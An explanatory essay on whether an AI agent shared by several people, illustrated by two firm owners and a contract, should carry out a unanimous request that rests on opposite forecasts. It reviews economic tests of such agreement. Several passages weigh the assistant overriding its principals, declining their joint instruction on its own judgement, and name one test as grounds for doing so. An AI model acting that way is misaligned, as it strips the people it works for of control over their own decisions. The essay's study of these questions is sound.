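# Should an AI Acting for a Group Carry Out Unanimous Requests That Rest on Conflicting Forecasts?

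## How people can agree on a request while expecting opposite results

People can agree on a choice for conflicting reasons. Mongin (2015) named this "spurious unanimity" in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. A memorial article, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war when each is confident of winning.

The problem arises for AI because one system may act for several people at once. Each of them is a principal, meaning a person or body on whose behalf the system acts and whose instructions it gives weight to. SpaceXSI's product announcement *Team Bots* (2026) describes AI agents that a whole team shares and that everyone in a Slack channel can question or supply with context. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that are shared across an organisation, follow the team's processes and ask for approval when they need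 it. Suppose all the principals ask such a system for the same thing, but only because they predict different futures. If the system can detect this, should it carry out the request, raise the conflict with them, or refuse? Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether such agreement deserves any weight, but they had governments, markets and voters in mind, so applying their conclusions to AI takes some inference.

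### Forecasts, values and the Pareto principle

A forecast, called a "belief" in the technical literature, is the probability a person gives to an event. A person's values are how good or bad they find each possible outcome, which economists measure with numbers called utilities. The expected utility of an option is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. If someone rates an outing at 10 in sunshine and 2 in rain, and thinks the chance of rain is 25%, the outing's expected utility for her is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, so she goes if staying at home has a utility of 6.

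In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage gave this procedure its standard foundation by proving that anyone whose choices under uncertainty meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The choices determine the person's probabilities exactly, but they leave open the zero point and unit of the utility scale, much as the same temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Comparing Ana's utility of 10 with Ben's utility of 10 therefore requires a further assumption.

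Under the Pareto principle, if everyone in a group prefers one option to another, the group's evaluation should rank the preferred option higher. A stronger version also applies when some people are indifferent and nobody objects. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) describes the principle as widely accepted in economics and in social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions, but adds that it leads to unacceptable conclusions under uncertainty.

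### Ana, Ben and the contract

Ana and Ben own a firm and share an AI assistant that can sign contracts for them. They are considering a contract whose effect depends on whether a regulator approves their product. If they sign and the regulator approves it, the firm will enter the mass market, which Ana wants and Ben would hate. If they sign and the regulator rejects it, the firm will stay a specialist workshop, which suits Ben but gives Ana nothing she cares about. If they don't sign, the firm will carry on as it is, which both find tolerable. Ana puts the probability of approval at 0.8 and Ben puts it at 0.2.

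| | Regulator approves | Regulator rejects | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Ana 10, Ben 0 | Ana 0, Ben 10 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Do not sign | Ana 6, Ben 6 | Ana 6, Ben 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each expects 8 from signing and 6 from not signing, so both tell the assistant to sign. By the Pareto principle, signing is the better choice for the pair.

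Let p be a probability of approval that Ana and Ben share. Signing gives Ana an expected 10p, which beats 6 only if p is above 0.6. It gives Ben 10(1 − p), which beats 6 only if p is below 0.4. No shared forecast would therefore lead both of them to favor signing. Ben would expect 2 and object if they both held Ana's forecast, and Ana would object if they both held Ben's. At p = 0.5, each would expect 5 from signing, so they would agree not to sign.

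Signing also produces less total utility. Ana and Ben get 10 units between them if they sign, however the regulator rules, and 12 if they don't. Their expectations for the contract add up to 16, which no ruling can deliver. This argument is less robust than the one about forecasts because it assumes that Ana's units are the same size as Ben's. If Ana's count double, signing yields 20 against 18 when the regulator approves and 10 against 18 when it does not, so the better choice depends on the ruling. Rescaling doesn't change the fact that no shared forecast makes signing better for both of them, because that argument compares Ana's outcomes only with her own and Ben's only with his.

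Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe a similar case in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel, although either may back out. Each rates winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. With these values, a man will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, and each man puts his own chance at 85 per cent or more. They disagree about which outcome is good and which is likely, and the two disagreements cancel out, so both choose to fight. If their forecasts were similar, at least one would back out and there would be no duel.

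### Why nobody has to be irrational

Mongin separates genuine unanimity, in which people share both a preference and the reasons for it, from spurious unanimity, in which they share only the preference. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and techniques that a way of life they think backward will disappear. The rest expect the neighbour's businesses to take little interest in so small a place, so that the bridge will add some convenience and leave that same way of life, which they treasure, intact. An international organisation will build the bridge once everyone agrees, and everyone does, but Mongin argues that their agreement carries no weight.

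He says his case against the Pareto principle holds even when everyone is ideally reflective and can give good reasons for their preferences. The unanimity is spurious because of how those reasons are distributed across the group, so one could examine each person separately without finding a fault.

Mongin explains this agreement algebraically. Suppose two people rank two outcomes in opposite ways. One option gives the first outcome if an event happens and the second if it does not, and the other option does the reverse. To find a person's expected gain from choosing the first option over the second, we subtract the probability she gives to the event not happening from the probability she gives to it happening, then multiply the result by how much more she values the first outcome than the second. If we compare the contract with an imaginary one that swaps the outcomes, Ana's expected gain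 is (0.8 − 0.2) × (10 − 0) = 6. Ben's is (0.2 − 0.8) × (0 − 10), which is also 6 because both differences are negative. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, whenever two people hold different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many choices on which they are spuriously unanimous.

Forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 may both be reasonable. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) considers two views of probability under which such a disagreement would not be a puzzle. If probabilities are quantities that science can measure, the forecasts will converge once someone points out the error. If they are only a mathematical device for describing choices, a difference in probabilities is no more troubling than a difference in taste. The paper finds neither view helpful for wars, inflation or market conditions, where informed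 people give very different estimates and can sometimes change one another's minds. A regulator's ruling seems to be a similar case. Ana and Ben may each have weighed the evidence sensibly, even though one of them is betting on the wrong outcome.

### Agreements that look the same from outside

Ana's and Ben's messages contain the same word. Other pairs of owners could send the same two messages for quite different reasons, and the assistant could not distinguish those pairs by the text alone.

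Suppose the contract guaranteed the disappointed owner 7 instead of the original 0. Ana and Ben would then each expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4 from signing. They would still make opposite forecasts and hope for opposite rulings, but signing would beat 6 for both of them whichever way the ruling went. Since neither would be relying on a correct forecast, their conflicting forecasts would give the assistant no reason to hesitate.

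People can also agree because their tastes differ, without any conflict between their forecasts. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues' 2014 paper, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice would give two bananas for an apple and Bob would give two apples for a banana, so they swap, and Alice ends up with two apples and Bob with two bananas. The paper compares this with a bet between Ann and Bill, who have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third, so Ann bets her dollar that it will and Bill bets his that it won't. The same equations describe the swap and the bet, and in both cases each person values the new position a third more than the old one. But the swap gives both people more of what they like, while the bet only moves a dollar from one person to the other. If Ann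 and Bill shared a forecast, they couldn't both expect to gain from the bet.

Mongin also objects to some agreements that rest on different tastes. In a second version of his bridge story, everyone knows for certain that the bridge will both destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics want only the destruction, the sentimentalists want only the comfort, and each group accepts the part it dislikes to get the part it likes. Mongin counts this agreement as spurious too, because the groups' reasons still oppose each other. The economists who use the fruit example accept trades that rest on taste, on the ground that tastes cannot be mistaken. For Ana and Ben, it is more useful to limit the term to agreement that depends on incompatible forecasts, because the regulator's ruling will prove one of them wrong, while no event could prove Alice wrong to like apples.

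The definition includes the word "depends" because forecasts can differ without the agreement resting on the difference. In another example from the 2014 paper, Agnes, a computer scientist, gives her start-up a 0.9 chance of success but will not risk her own money. Barry, an investor, gives it 0.3. He puts up $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit, and even by his own forecast he can expect to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Agnes has no money at stake, so she gains by either forecast. Economists have devised formal tests to distinguish deals like this one from bets like Ann and Bill's.

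The remaining case that looks similar is when someone goes along with a plan they do not want. Ben might share Ana's forecast of 0.8, expect only 2 from the contract, and write "sign" because he is tired of arguing. Mongin gives the example of a president elected unanimously although some voters preferred another candidate, and a few may even have thought the winner the worst on the list, but voted for the winner for strategic reasons. The Pareto principle does not apply in such cases because it concerns what people prefer, and a vote or an instruction is only evidence of that.

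### Where an AI system meets such agreement, and what it can do

The simplest setting is an assistant that receives an instruction and acts on it soon afterwards, as in the contract example. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, model a shared assistant as one agent that picks the action with the highest weighted sum of its users' utilities, within rules about authority and privacy. They tested 26 language models and found that leading ones often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' objectives conflicted. In one of their scenarios, a chief executive orders a team to stop developing a model while an engineer asks to continue. Ana and Ben would look like an easier case because their instructions match. The formula would not reveal their conflicting forecasts either, because it assigns each user's utility to the action as a whole and so treats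 an 8 that rests on an optimistic forecast the same as an 8 that is certain.

People still have practical reasons to share one agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and Namchittai, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each agent served one user, across five leading models and 77 scenarios. The single agent produced better results for the group in all four environments, even when the separate agents could talk to one another. The scenarios concern shared budgets, calendars, bookings and release deadlines, and don't test conflicting predictions. But a shared agent is also the one most likely to receive both forecasts, though how much it receives depends on its design. SpaceXSI's Team Bots, for instance, keep each person's conversations private and hold separate memories for each user, but everyone in a Slack channel can see the bots' replies there.

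An agent may instead follow a policy its principals agreed on in advance. Ana and Ben could settle in January that the agent will sign in June and then run the firm as the regulator's ruling dictates. News may arrive before June. Once the regulator has ruled, one of them will have 0 instead of a safe 6 and will probably want the agent to stop. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) describes the same pattern in the choice of a voting rule. Supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds rule because each camp believes more than two thirds of the voters are on its side.

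The third setting is training. Developers commonly show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better. They use these ratings to train a reward model, which scores outputs, and then use the scores to train the AI system. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that this already combines different people's preferences, in a way that is hard to inspect. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) says that the usual methods treat conflicting ratings as noisy measurements of one shared standard. Spurious unanimity would not show up even as noise. If Ana and Ben were raters and both preferred an answer that recommended signing, the data would contain two identical comparisons and no record of either forecast. Raters are also not principals in the ordinary sense,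 because the finished system does not take instructions from them.

A system that knows about the conflict can execute the request, question it or override it. Executing means carrying out the request as given, so the assistant signs, and after the ruling one owner has 10 and the other has 0. Questioning means revealing or probing the conflict before acting. The assistant could ask each owner what ruling they expect, or tell them that their forecasts differ. They might then move towards 0.5 and both withdraw the request, Ben might come round to Ana's 0.8 and withdraw alone, or they might hear each other out, change nothing and repeat the instruction. Questioning is possible only if there is someone to ask. An agent months into a policy may still be able to reach its principals, but a developer who wants the raters' reasons generally has to collect them along with the ratings.

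Overriding means declining the request or doing something else on the system's own judgement. Leaving the contract unsigned gives each owner 6 and goes against what both of them asked for. The critics of spurious unanimity offer less support for overriding than one might expect. Mongin holds that such agreement commits an observer neither to the shared preference nor to its opposite. Gilboa and colleagues, in their paper with the duel example, say explicitly that they argue only against using the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not against the duel taking place. An assistant that refuses to sign therefore needs its own reason. It could cite the owners' total utility, which is 10 if it signs and 12 if it doesn't. That comparison requires no forecast, but by relying on it the assistant decides for the owners that a unit of Ana's utility counts as much as a unit of Ben's.

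## Tests for whether an agreement depends on conflicting forecasts

Before an assistant can decide how to treat a unanimous request, it must determine whether the agreement depends on conflicting forecasts. Economists' tests for this differ in how much agreement they require and in what the assistant must know to apply them.

### Three contracts

The tests are easiest to compare when applied to the same cases. One case is the original contract, which both owners favor because Ana puts the probability of approval at 0.8 and Ben puts it at 0.2.

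A safe contract, like the earlier variant with a guaranteed 7, makes the owners' disagreement harmless because signing is better for both whether or not the regulator approves the product. Each owner gets 10 with approval and 7 without it, compared with 6 for not signing. With the same forecasts as before, Ana expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4 from signing and Ben expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.6, so both tell the assistant to sign.

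A three-way contract pays according to whether the regulator approves the product for general sale, licenses it for specialists only, or bans it. Ana gets 10 from general approval, Ben gets 10 from the specialist licence, and each gets nothing otherwise. Ana gives the three rulings probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and Ben gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Each expects 8 from signing and 4.8 from not signing, so they again agree to sign.

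### Requiring people to agree already

Mongin considers a rule under which a shared preference counts if and only if people also rank the relevant events in the same order of probability and the outcomes in the same order of utility. Only the order matters, so two owners who put the chance of approval at 0.9 and 0.6 count as agreeing, because both think approval is more likely than rejection. An assistant could apply the rule without any numbers if it knew which ruling each owner thought more likely and which result each preferred.

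The original contract and the three-way contract both fail, since in each case the owners expect and hope for different rulings. The safe contract also fails because, although Ana and Ben rank its results in the same order, she thinks approval is more likely than rejection and he thinks the opposite. This contract pays off either way, so one could argue that their preference for it doesn't depend on a forecast. But to make that exception, the assistant would need some method for telling when a forecast matters, which the rule was meant to supply. The rule also excludes ordinary investments. The agreement between Agnes and Barry, the computer scientist and investor from the earlier example, would fail because she thinks her start-up will probably succeed and he thinks it will probably fail.

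Mongin offers the rule only tentatively. It avoids an impossibility theorem about combining people's preferences consistently, but he eventually finds the rule unconvincing because two people who agree on a probability may each have evidence the other lacks.

Gilboa and colleagues (2004) define a lottery as an option whose outcome depends only on events to which everyone gives the same probability. Their condition, restricted Pareto, requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Not signing is a lottery because its result is certain. None of the three contracts is a lottery, because Ana and Ben give different probabilities to the rulings. Restricted Pareto therefore does not apply directly to any of the contracts, even the safe one.

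Restricted Pareto constrains how the group evaluates all other options. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads. One option gives one outcome on heads and another on tails, and a second option swaps the two outcomes. Both owners are indifferent between these options, so the group must be too. The group can be indifferent whatever the two outcomes are only if it also gives heads a probability of 0.5. Gilboa and colleagues build on this to prove that the group's probability for any event must be a linear combination of its members' probabilities, with weights that add up to one. The group's utility must likewise be a weighted sum of theirs, which follows from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 for groups whose members agree on all probabilities. Conversely, any group that combines forecasts and utilities in this way satisfies restricted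 Pareto.

For Ana and Ben, the group's probability of approval would be 0.8v + 0.2(1 − v), where v is the weight on Ana's forecast. The weights on their utilities are separate, so the group could rely mainly on Ana's forecast while giving most of the weight to Ben's utility. The theorem alone also allows negative weights, which would count a gain for Ben as a loss for the group. Further conditions are needed to rule these out.

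If both owners' utilities have positive weight, the group prefers to sign the safe contract, because every result gives both owners more than 6. Whether it prefers to sign the original contract depends on the weights. Equal weights favor not signing, by 12 to 10. If the group adopted Ana's forecast and counted her utility four times as much as Ben's, signing would score 4 × 8 + 2 = 34 and not signing 5 × 6 = 30. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, adds conditions that fix the weights, at least for groups of three or more. The group counts everyone's forecast equally and rescales each person's utilities from 0 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best before adding them. If Ana and Ben use the same formula, and the contract's results are the best and worst that either could face, signing scores 1 and not signing 1.2.

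To use restricted Pareto directly, the assistant would need to know exactly which probabilities its principals share. If Ana gave an event a probability of 0.50 and Ben gave it 0.51, the condition would not apply to any option that depended on that event. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply restricted Pareto would already know enough to pool their private information. It also objects that the condition can impose a ranking that everyone would reject after such pooling.

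### Looking for one forecast that would satisfy everyone

The common-forecast test is the plain name for what Gilboa and colleagues called no-betting Pareto in 2014. It has two conditions:

- Everyone whom the change affects prefers it, by that person's own forecast. A change affects someone if it makes a difference to that person's utility in at least one possible event.
- There is some single forecast by which all of these people would expect to gain.

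Nobody has to hold the forecast in the second condition, and it doesn't have to lie between the forecasts that people do hold. The test therefore requires much less agreement than Mongin's rule or restricted Pareto. Ana and Ben can disagree by any amount, as long as there is some forecast that would lead both of them to want the contract if they shared it.

The original contract fails because no shared forecast makes signing better for both owners. The safe contract passes under any forecast. The three-way contract also passes, because under a forecast of 0.5 for general approval, 0.5 for the specialist licence and 0 for a ban, each owner has an expected 5, which is better than 4.8.

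The assistant can also run the test without searching for a forecast. Gilboa and colleagues prove that the second condition fails exactly when, under some set of weights on people's utilities, the change doesn't raise the weighted total in any event. Equal weights show that the original contract fails the condition, because signing lowers the total whatever the regulator decides. Using equal weights doesn't assume that Ana's units are worth the same as Ben's, since any weights with this property would prove the same point. No such weights exist for the three-way contract, so it meets the condition. If Ana's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, the weighted total from signing is 10w after general approval and 10(1 − w) after a specialist licence. One of these is always at least 5, while the total from not signing is always 4.8.

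Gilboa and colleagues also show why the test's name mentions betting. When the outcomes are sums of money, any trade that everyone wants but that fails the test can be turned into a pure bet. At least some of the same people would accept a small stake in that bet even if they started with amounts that did not depend on events. A bookmaker could design the bet from the trade and the parties' utilities alone, without learning anyone's exact forecast.

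The test is practical because it doesn't require forecasts. If the principals are sincere, the request itself shows that everyone wants the change, and the second condition depends only on their values. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) show in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* that a computer can check the second condition in polynomial time, so the work stays manageable as the numbers of people and events grow. Values, like forecasts, can be hard to observe. Gilboa and colleagues imagine regulators applying the test to pension funds and banks, using standard utility functions chosen in advance for each kind of institution. Ana and Ben's assistant has no such functions and would have to learn their values from what they tell it.

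The AI would also have to be careful about which events it includes. Suppose someone points out that a foreign company might buy the firm and make both owners rich, but only if they have signed. Ana and Ben both give this a probability of zero. But a forecast that treats the purchase as certain makes signing better for both, so the original contract now passes the test. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this problem with an example in which the added event brings everyone eternal bliss. They conclude that whoever applies the test must define the possible events carefully.

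Gayer and colleagues prove that two changes can each pass the test although the combined change fails it, which is a problem for an assistant that acts in stages. Suppose Ana and Ben first move from the status quo, worth 6 to each of them, to a draft deal that gives Ana 9 on approval and 0 on rejection, and gives Ben 7 either way. Ana expects 7.2 and Ben expects 7, and the step passes because both would gain by Ana's forecast. They then replace the draft with the original contract, which raises Ana's expectation from 7.2 to 8 and Ben's from 7 to 8. This step passes because both would also gain by Ben's forecast of 0.2, Ana from 1.8 to 2 and Ben from 7 to 8. The assistant would then have approved, in two steps, the contract that fails when Ana and Ben ask for it directly. Gayer and colleagues show that no series of passing trades can add up to a pure bet if the total wealth in each event stays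 fixed. When the total changes, as it does here, the assistant should compare the final position with the first one as well as checking each step.

### Using the forecasts that people hold

Gayer and colleagues also propose a stricter test, which they call Unanimity Pareto. To pass, a change must benefit everyone under every party's forecast, including their own. A change that passes also benefits everyone under any mixture of those forecasts, meaning a weighted average such as 30 per cent Ana's and 70 per cent Ben's. Changes that pass can be combined safely in any number. With n people, the test takes n² comparisons. The safe contract passes. The original contract fails, and so does the three-way contract, because Ben would expect only 1 from it under Ana's forecast.

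This stricter test and the common-forecast test can give different results even for deals that are not bets. In an example from the same paper, Ada has an idea for a start-up that will take her 16 hours a day for three years, and Babbage will invest $1 million for half the profits. She puts the chance of success at 90 per cent and he puts it at 30 per cent. A 30 per cent chance makes the investment worthwhile for him, but he does not think it justifies Ada's sacrifice. The deal passes the common-forecast test because both would gain by Ada's forecast, but it fails the stricter test because Babbage would profit from what he regards as her mistake.

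Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, go further and set aside the preferences people form from their own forecasts. In their belief-neutral comparison, a planner assigns a weight to each person's utility and calculates the expected weighted total for two options under every mixture of the parties' forecasts. One option is superior if its total is at least as high under every mixture and higher under at least one.

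The main example is a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about whether a pillow has a natural filling. Joe thinks the chance is 0.9 and Bob thinks it is 0.1. The loser will pay the winner $100, but they have to cut the pillow open to find out who is right, and the winner will replace it for $50. Each expects a profit of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35. By Joe's forecast, however, the bet costs Bob an expected $85, and by Bob's forecast it costs Joe the same. Together they lose $50 under any forecast, which is the price of the new pillow. If their gains and losses count equally, not betting is better.

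With equal weights, the comparison supports signing the safe contract but not the original one. For the three-way contract, the owners agree on a 0.1 chance of a ban, so every mixture of their forecasts keeps that chance. Signing therefore has an expected total of 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 9.6 for not signing. This result is more sensitive to the weights than the result for the original contract. Not signing the three-way contract stays ahead as long as neither owner's units count for more than about 1.19 times the other's, while for the original contract the limit is twice.

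Brunnermeier and colleagues have a second version for planners who do not want to choose weights. An option is efficient if, under every mixture, no available alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. It is inefficient if every mixture has such an alternative, even if the alternative differs between mixtures. If the only choices are to sign or not to sign, not signing the original contract is efficient, because no mixture makes signing at least as good for both owners. Signing is neither efficient nor inefficient, because both would lose under the even mixture but Ana would gain under her own forecast. The same is true of the three-way contract. If Ana and Ben could also compensate each other, the assistant would have to count each possible payment as a further alternative.

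Some pairs of options remain unranked. Brunnermeier and colleagues alter the pillow bet so that Bob thinks the filling is probably poisonous and removing it would bring a benefit of $100. The bet then has a positive total by Bob's forecast and a negative total by Joe's. If a planner finds neither efficient nor inefficient options, they advise leaving the market alone. The closest equivalent for an assistant is presumably to do as it is told.

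Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that the planner knows that somebody's forecast is distorted, for example by overconfidence, and has ruled out other reasons for the trade, such as the possibility that Joe and Bob enjoyed betting. To show how a planner could establish distortion, they cite evidence that people who invest in companies close to their profession tend to lose money. The losses rule out inside knowledge as the explanation, and these investors cannot be hedging against trouble at work, because that would mean investing elsewhere. An assistant that has received two one-word instructions has no evidence of this kind. Ana and Ben may disagree about the regulator because they began with different assumptions, and Brunnermeier and colleagues leave such cases out of their analysis.

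### Where the verdicts differ

| Test | Original contract | Safe contract | Three-way contract | What the assistant must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongin's rule | Fails | Fails | Fails | How each owner ranks the events and the outcomes |
| Restricted Pareto (Gilboa and colleagues, 2004) | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | Exactly which probabilities the owners share, and their values |
| Common-forecast test (Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) | Fails | Passes | Passes | The owners' values |
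| Unanimity Pareto (Gayer and colleagues) | Fails | Passes | Fails | The owners' values and forecasts |
| Belief-neutral comparison, equal weights (Brunnermeier and colleagues) | Not signing is superior | Signing is superior | Not signing is superior | Values on a common scale, forecasts, and evidence of distortion |

When a group's agreement fails the common-forecast test, that agreement is no longer a reason to sign, but the test never ranks the status quo above a contract that everyone prefers. The belief-neutral comparison can rank the status quo higher, which would give an assistant grounds to override its principals.

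The tests that require agreement give a different result for the safe contract than the tests that check whether a disagreement matters. Mongin's rule and restricted Pareto seem too strict here, because an assistant that hesitated over this contract would not be protecting its principals from any harm.

The three-way contract is a harder case because the result depends on which forecasts the assistant should consider. Under a common forecast, both owners gain only if general approval and the specialist licence each have a probability above 0.48, which leaves less than 0.04 for a ban. Ana and Ben both put the probability of a ban at 0.1. The contract therefore passes the common-forecast test only if the assistant disregards the one probability on which they agree. Brunnermeier and colleagues would not allow this in their basic version, because any mixture of the two forecasts also gives a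 ban a probability of 0.1.

Gilboa and colleagues defend the wider choice by arguing that when two people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and so both may be. In their example, Amy gives three events probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while Bruce gives them 0.3, 0.325 and 0.375. Amy gains from a proposed change if the first event is likelier than the third, and Bruce gains if the second is likelier than the first. A forecast of 0.325, 0.375 and 0.3 would satisfy both of them. It isn't a mixture of their forecasts, because they both consider the third event at least as likely as the second. But it differs from each of their forecasts by less than 0.08 on every event, so it would be strange to rule it out.

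The argument is less persuasive when an agreement passes only because of a forecast far from what the parties believe. In another example from Gilboa and colleagues, Abigail is certain of one event and Bart of another, and their joint investment passes only because of a third event that both consider impossible. Gilboa and colleagues accept this result because an observer who sees two people certain of incompatible things has reason to doubt their other beliefs too. But in the three-way contract, nothing suggests that Ana and Ben are wrong about the ban. No mixture of their forecasts predicts a gain for both, so an assistant that knows those forecasts has good reason to be suspicious of the pass.

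### Agreeing on a voting rule

The question of which forecasts to include also arises when people choose a rule for future decisions. Nakada and colleagues measure a rule by each voter's responsiveness, the probability that the group's decision will match that voter's wishes. They call a rule robust for a set of forecasts if, under each forecast in the set, at least one voter has a responsiveness above one half. If a rule is not robust, then under at least one of those forecasts every voter would do at least as well if the group always did the opposite of what the rule selects.

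Nakada and colleagues prove that a rule is robust exactly when voters can be given non-negative weights that keep their weighted average responsiveness above one half under every forecast in the set. If the set contains every possible forecast, only weighted majority rules without ties are robust. If it contains only mixtures of the voters' own forecasts, robustness is the same as belief-neutral efficiency in a choice between the rule and its opposite.

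Suppose there are nine voters and an amendment needs six votes to pass. Its supporters expect seven voters to support it, while its opponents expect seven to oppose it. Seven voters get their way under either forecast, so average responsiveness is 7/9 under every mixture and the two-thirds rule is robust. Now suppose that exactly five voters support the amendment, with any five equally likely. The amendment will fail, and each voter has only a 4/9 chance of being on the winning side. All nine would do better with the opposite rule. The test does not detect this because both camps expected a lopsided vote, so no mixture of their forecasts gives any weight to a close one. An agent whose principals have agreed on a policy in advance could make the same mistake by checking the policy only against their forecasts.

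### Sharing a range of forecasts

Kurata and Nakamura (2025) show in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* that spurious unanimity could persist even if Ana and Ben had the same information and were equally unsure what to make of it. In their model, a person may find a set of probabilities plausible, and considers one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under all of them.

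They describe two politicians comparing a reform with the status quo. There are two possible states of the world, and both politicians think the probability of the first is between 0.2 and 0.8. The reform gives the first politician 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, and gives the second politician the reverse. The status quo gives both 0. At a probability of 0.8, the first politician expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, so she will not say that the status quo is at least as good. The second politician won't say so either, because he expects 10 at a probability of 0.2. The two politicians reach the same conclusion by relying on opposite ends of a range they share.

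Kurata and Nakamura then consider the principle that if nobody judges one option to be at least as good as another, the group should not do so either. In this example, the reform gives the two politicians a combined −40 in either state, so a group that counts them equally has to prefer the status quo, which violates the principle. Their theorem shows more generally that when people's tastes are sufficiently different, a group that follows the principle can give weight to more than one person's tastes only if those people share a single exact forecast, not just a range of forecasts.

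The result concerns people who withhold a judgement rather than people who ask for something, but an assistant could easily face such a case. Suppose Ana and Ben both think that the probability of approval is between 0.2 and 0.8. Each would value the original contract at anything from 2 to 8, compared with 6 for not signing, so each might reply that signing could be better. If the assistant treated these replies as permission, it would be relying on a probability of 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben, as in the original example. Comparing their forecasts would not detect the problem, because they are identical. The second condition of the common-forecast test would, because no single probability makes signing better for both.

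### When the assistant knows only rough forecasts

People rarely attach numbers to their predictions. Ana might write that approval is "very likely", while Ben writes that he "wouldn't count on it". Restricted Pareto is little use with such messages because it requires exact agreement on probabilities. Mongin's rule needs only a ranking, which the assistant may be able to infer from the messages, but it would make the assistant hesitate over the safe contract.

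The common-forecast test suits this situation best because the assistant doesn't have to translate the messages into probabilities. The assistant can also misjudge values somewhat without changing the result. The original contract would fail if not signing were worth anything from 5 to 10 to each owner, so an estimate of 6 can be off by 1 and the contract still fails. The margin is narrower for the three-way contract, which passes when not signing is worth 4.8 and fails when it is worth 5.

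The test is less reliable when the principals have no precise forecasts. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test's definition may be too narrow for such people. If their agreement fails the test, the assistant has a reason to look at it more closely, but the failure does not prove that the principals are betting against each other.

Rough forecasts can still help check an agreement that has passed. The assistant can identify which forecasts would make everyone gain and check whether they contradict anything the principals agree on. Under the safe contract, everyone gains whatever the forecast, so there is nothing to contradict. For the three-way contract, the assistant needs to know whether Ana and Ben both think a ban has more than a 4 per cent chance, not whether Ana's confidence in general approval is 0.7 or 0.9. If they both do, no mixture of their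 forecasts would make both of them gain, and the assistant should treat their agreement as spurious even though it passed.

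## Whether an agreement binds the system that receives it

Suppose the assistant has concluded that Ana and Ben agree on the contract only because they forecast opposite rulings. It must still either sign or not sign. Mongin argues that such agreement has no force, but he was writing about people who judge what is good for a society. His argument does not by itself free the assistant to refuse Ana and Ben, who have given it an instruction rather than asked for a judgement.

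### Why conflicting reasons settle nothing for an evaluator

Mongin's argument concerns a "social observer" who must rank two options for a group. Everyone in the group prefers the same option, and he asks whether the observer has to rank it higher as well. He starts from three premises:

- The observer must have reasons for ranking one option above the other.
- People's preferences between the options are not, taken alone, reasons for the observer.
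- The observer may draw reasons only from people's preferences and from the reasons people have for them.

In the bridge story, the observer is the international organisation that has offered to build the bridge. It means well and cost is not an issue, but it should still be able to explain why a bridge would make the poor country better off.

The most surprising premise is that preferences are not reasons, and Mongin supports it with everyday cases. Someone may prefer reading to gymnastics, but it doesn't follow that she should read instead of exercising, and enjoying books hardly entitles her to demand more money for libraries. A smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better for him overall, counting the pleasure he would lose. Agreement doesn't change this, because if everybody prefers one route for a new motorway, they may all have overlooked its effect on the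 environment.

The organisation may use only the inhabitants' reasons, so it can't add its own opinion of the traditional way of life or its own forecast of the trade across the bridge. The inhabitants' reasons conflict. Some people want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life, and the rest want it because they expect the old way of life to survive. The premises supply no principle for deciding between these reasons, so the organisation can't reach a verdict. The agreement therefore doesn't oblige it to favor the bridge. Mongin adds that the agreement doesn't oblige it to oppose the bridge either. An observer who considered Ana's and Ben's reasons in the same way would have no ground for ranking the contract above or below the status quo.

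One could object that Mongin concedes too much for his argument to work. He accepts that satisfying people's tastes contributes to their welfare and is one consideration among others. If a shared preference has even a little weight, it could decide the matter when all the other reasons cancel out. The best answer is that Ana and Ben want to sign the contract because of what they think will follow from it, not because they have a taste for signing contracts, just as nobody in Mongin's story cares about the bridge as such. If they had asked the assistant to book a dinner they would both enjoy, their preference alone would be a good reason to book it.

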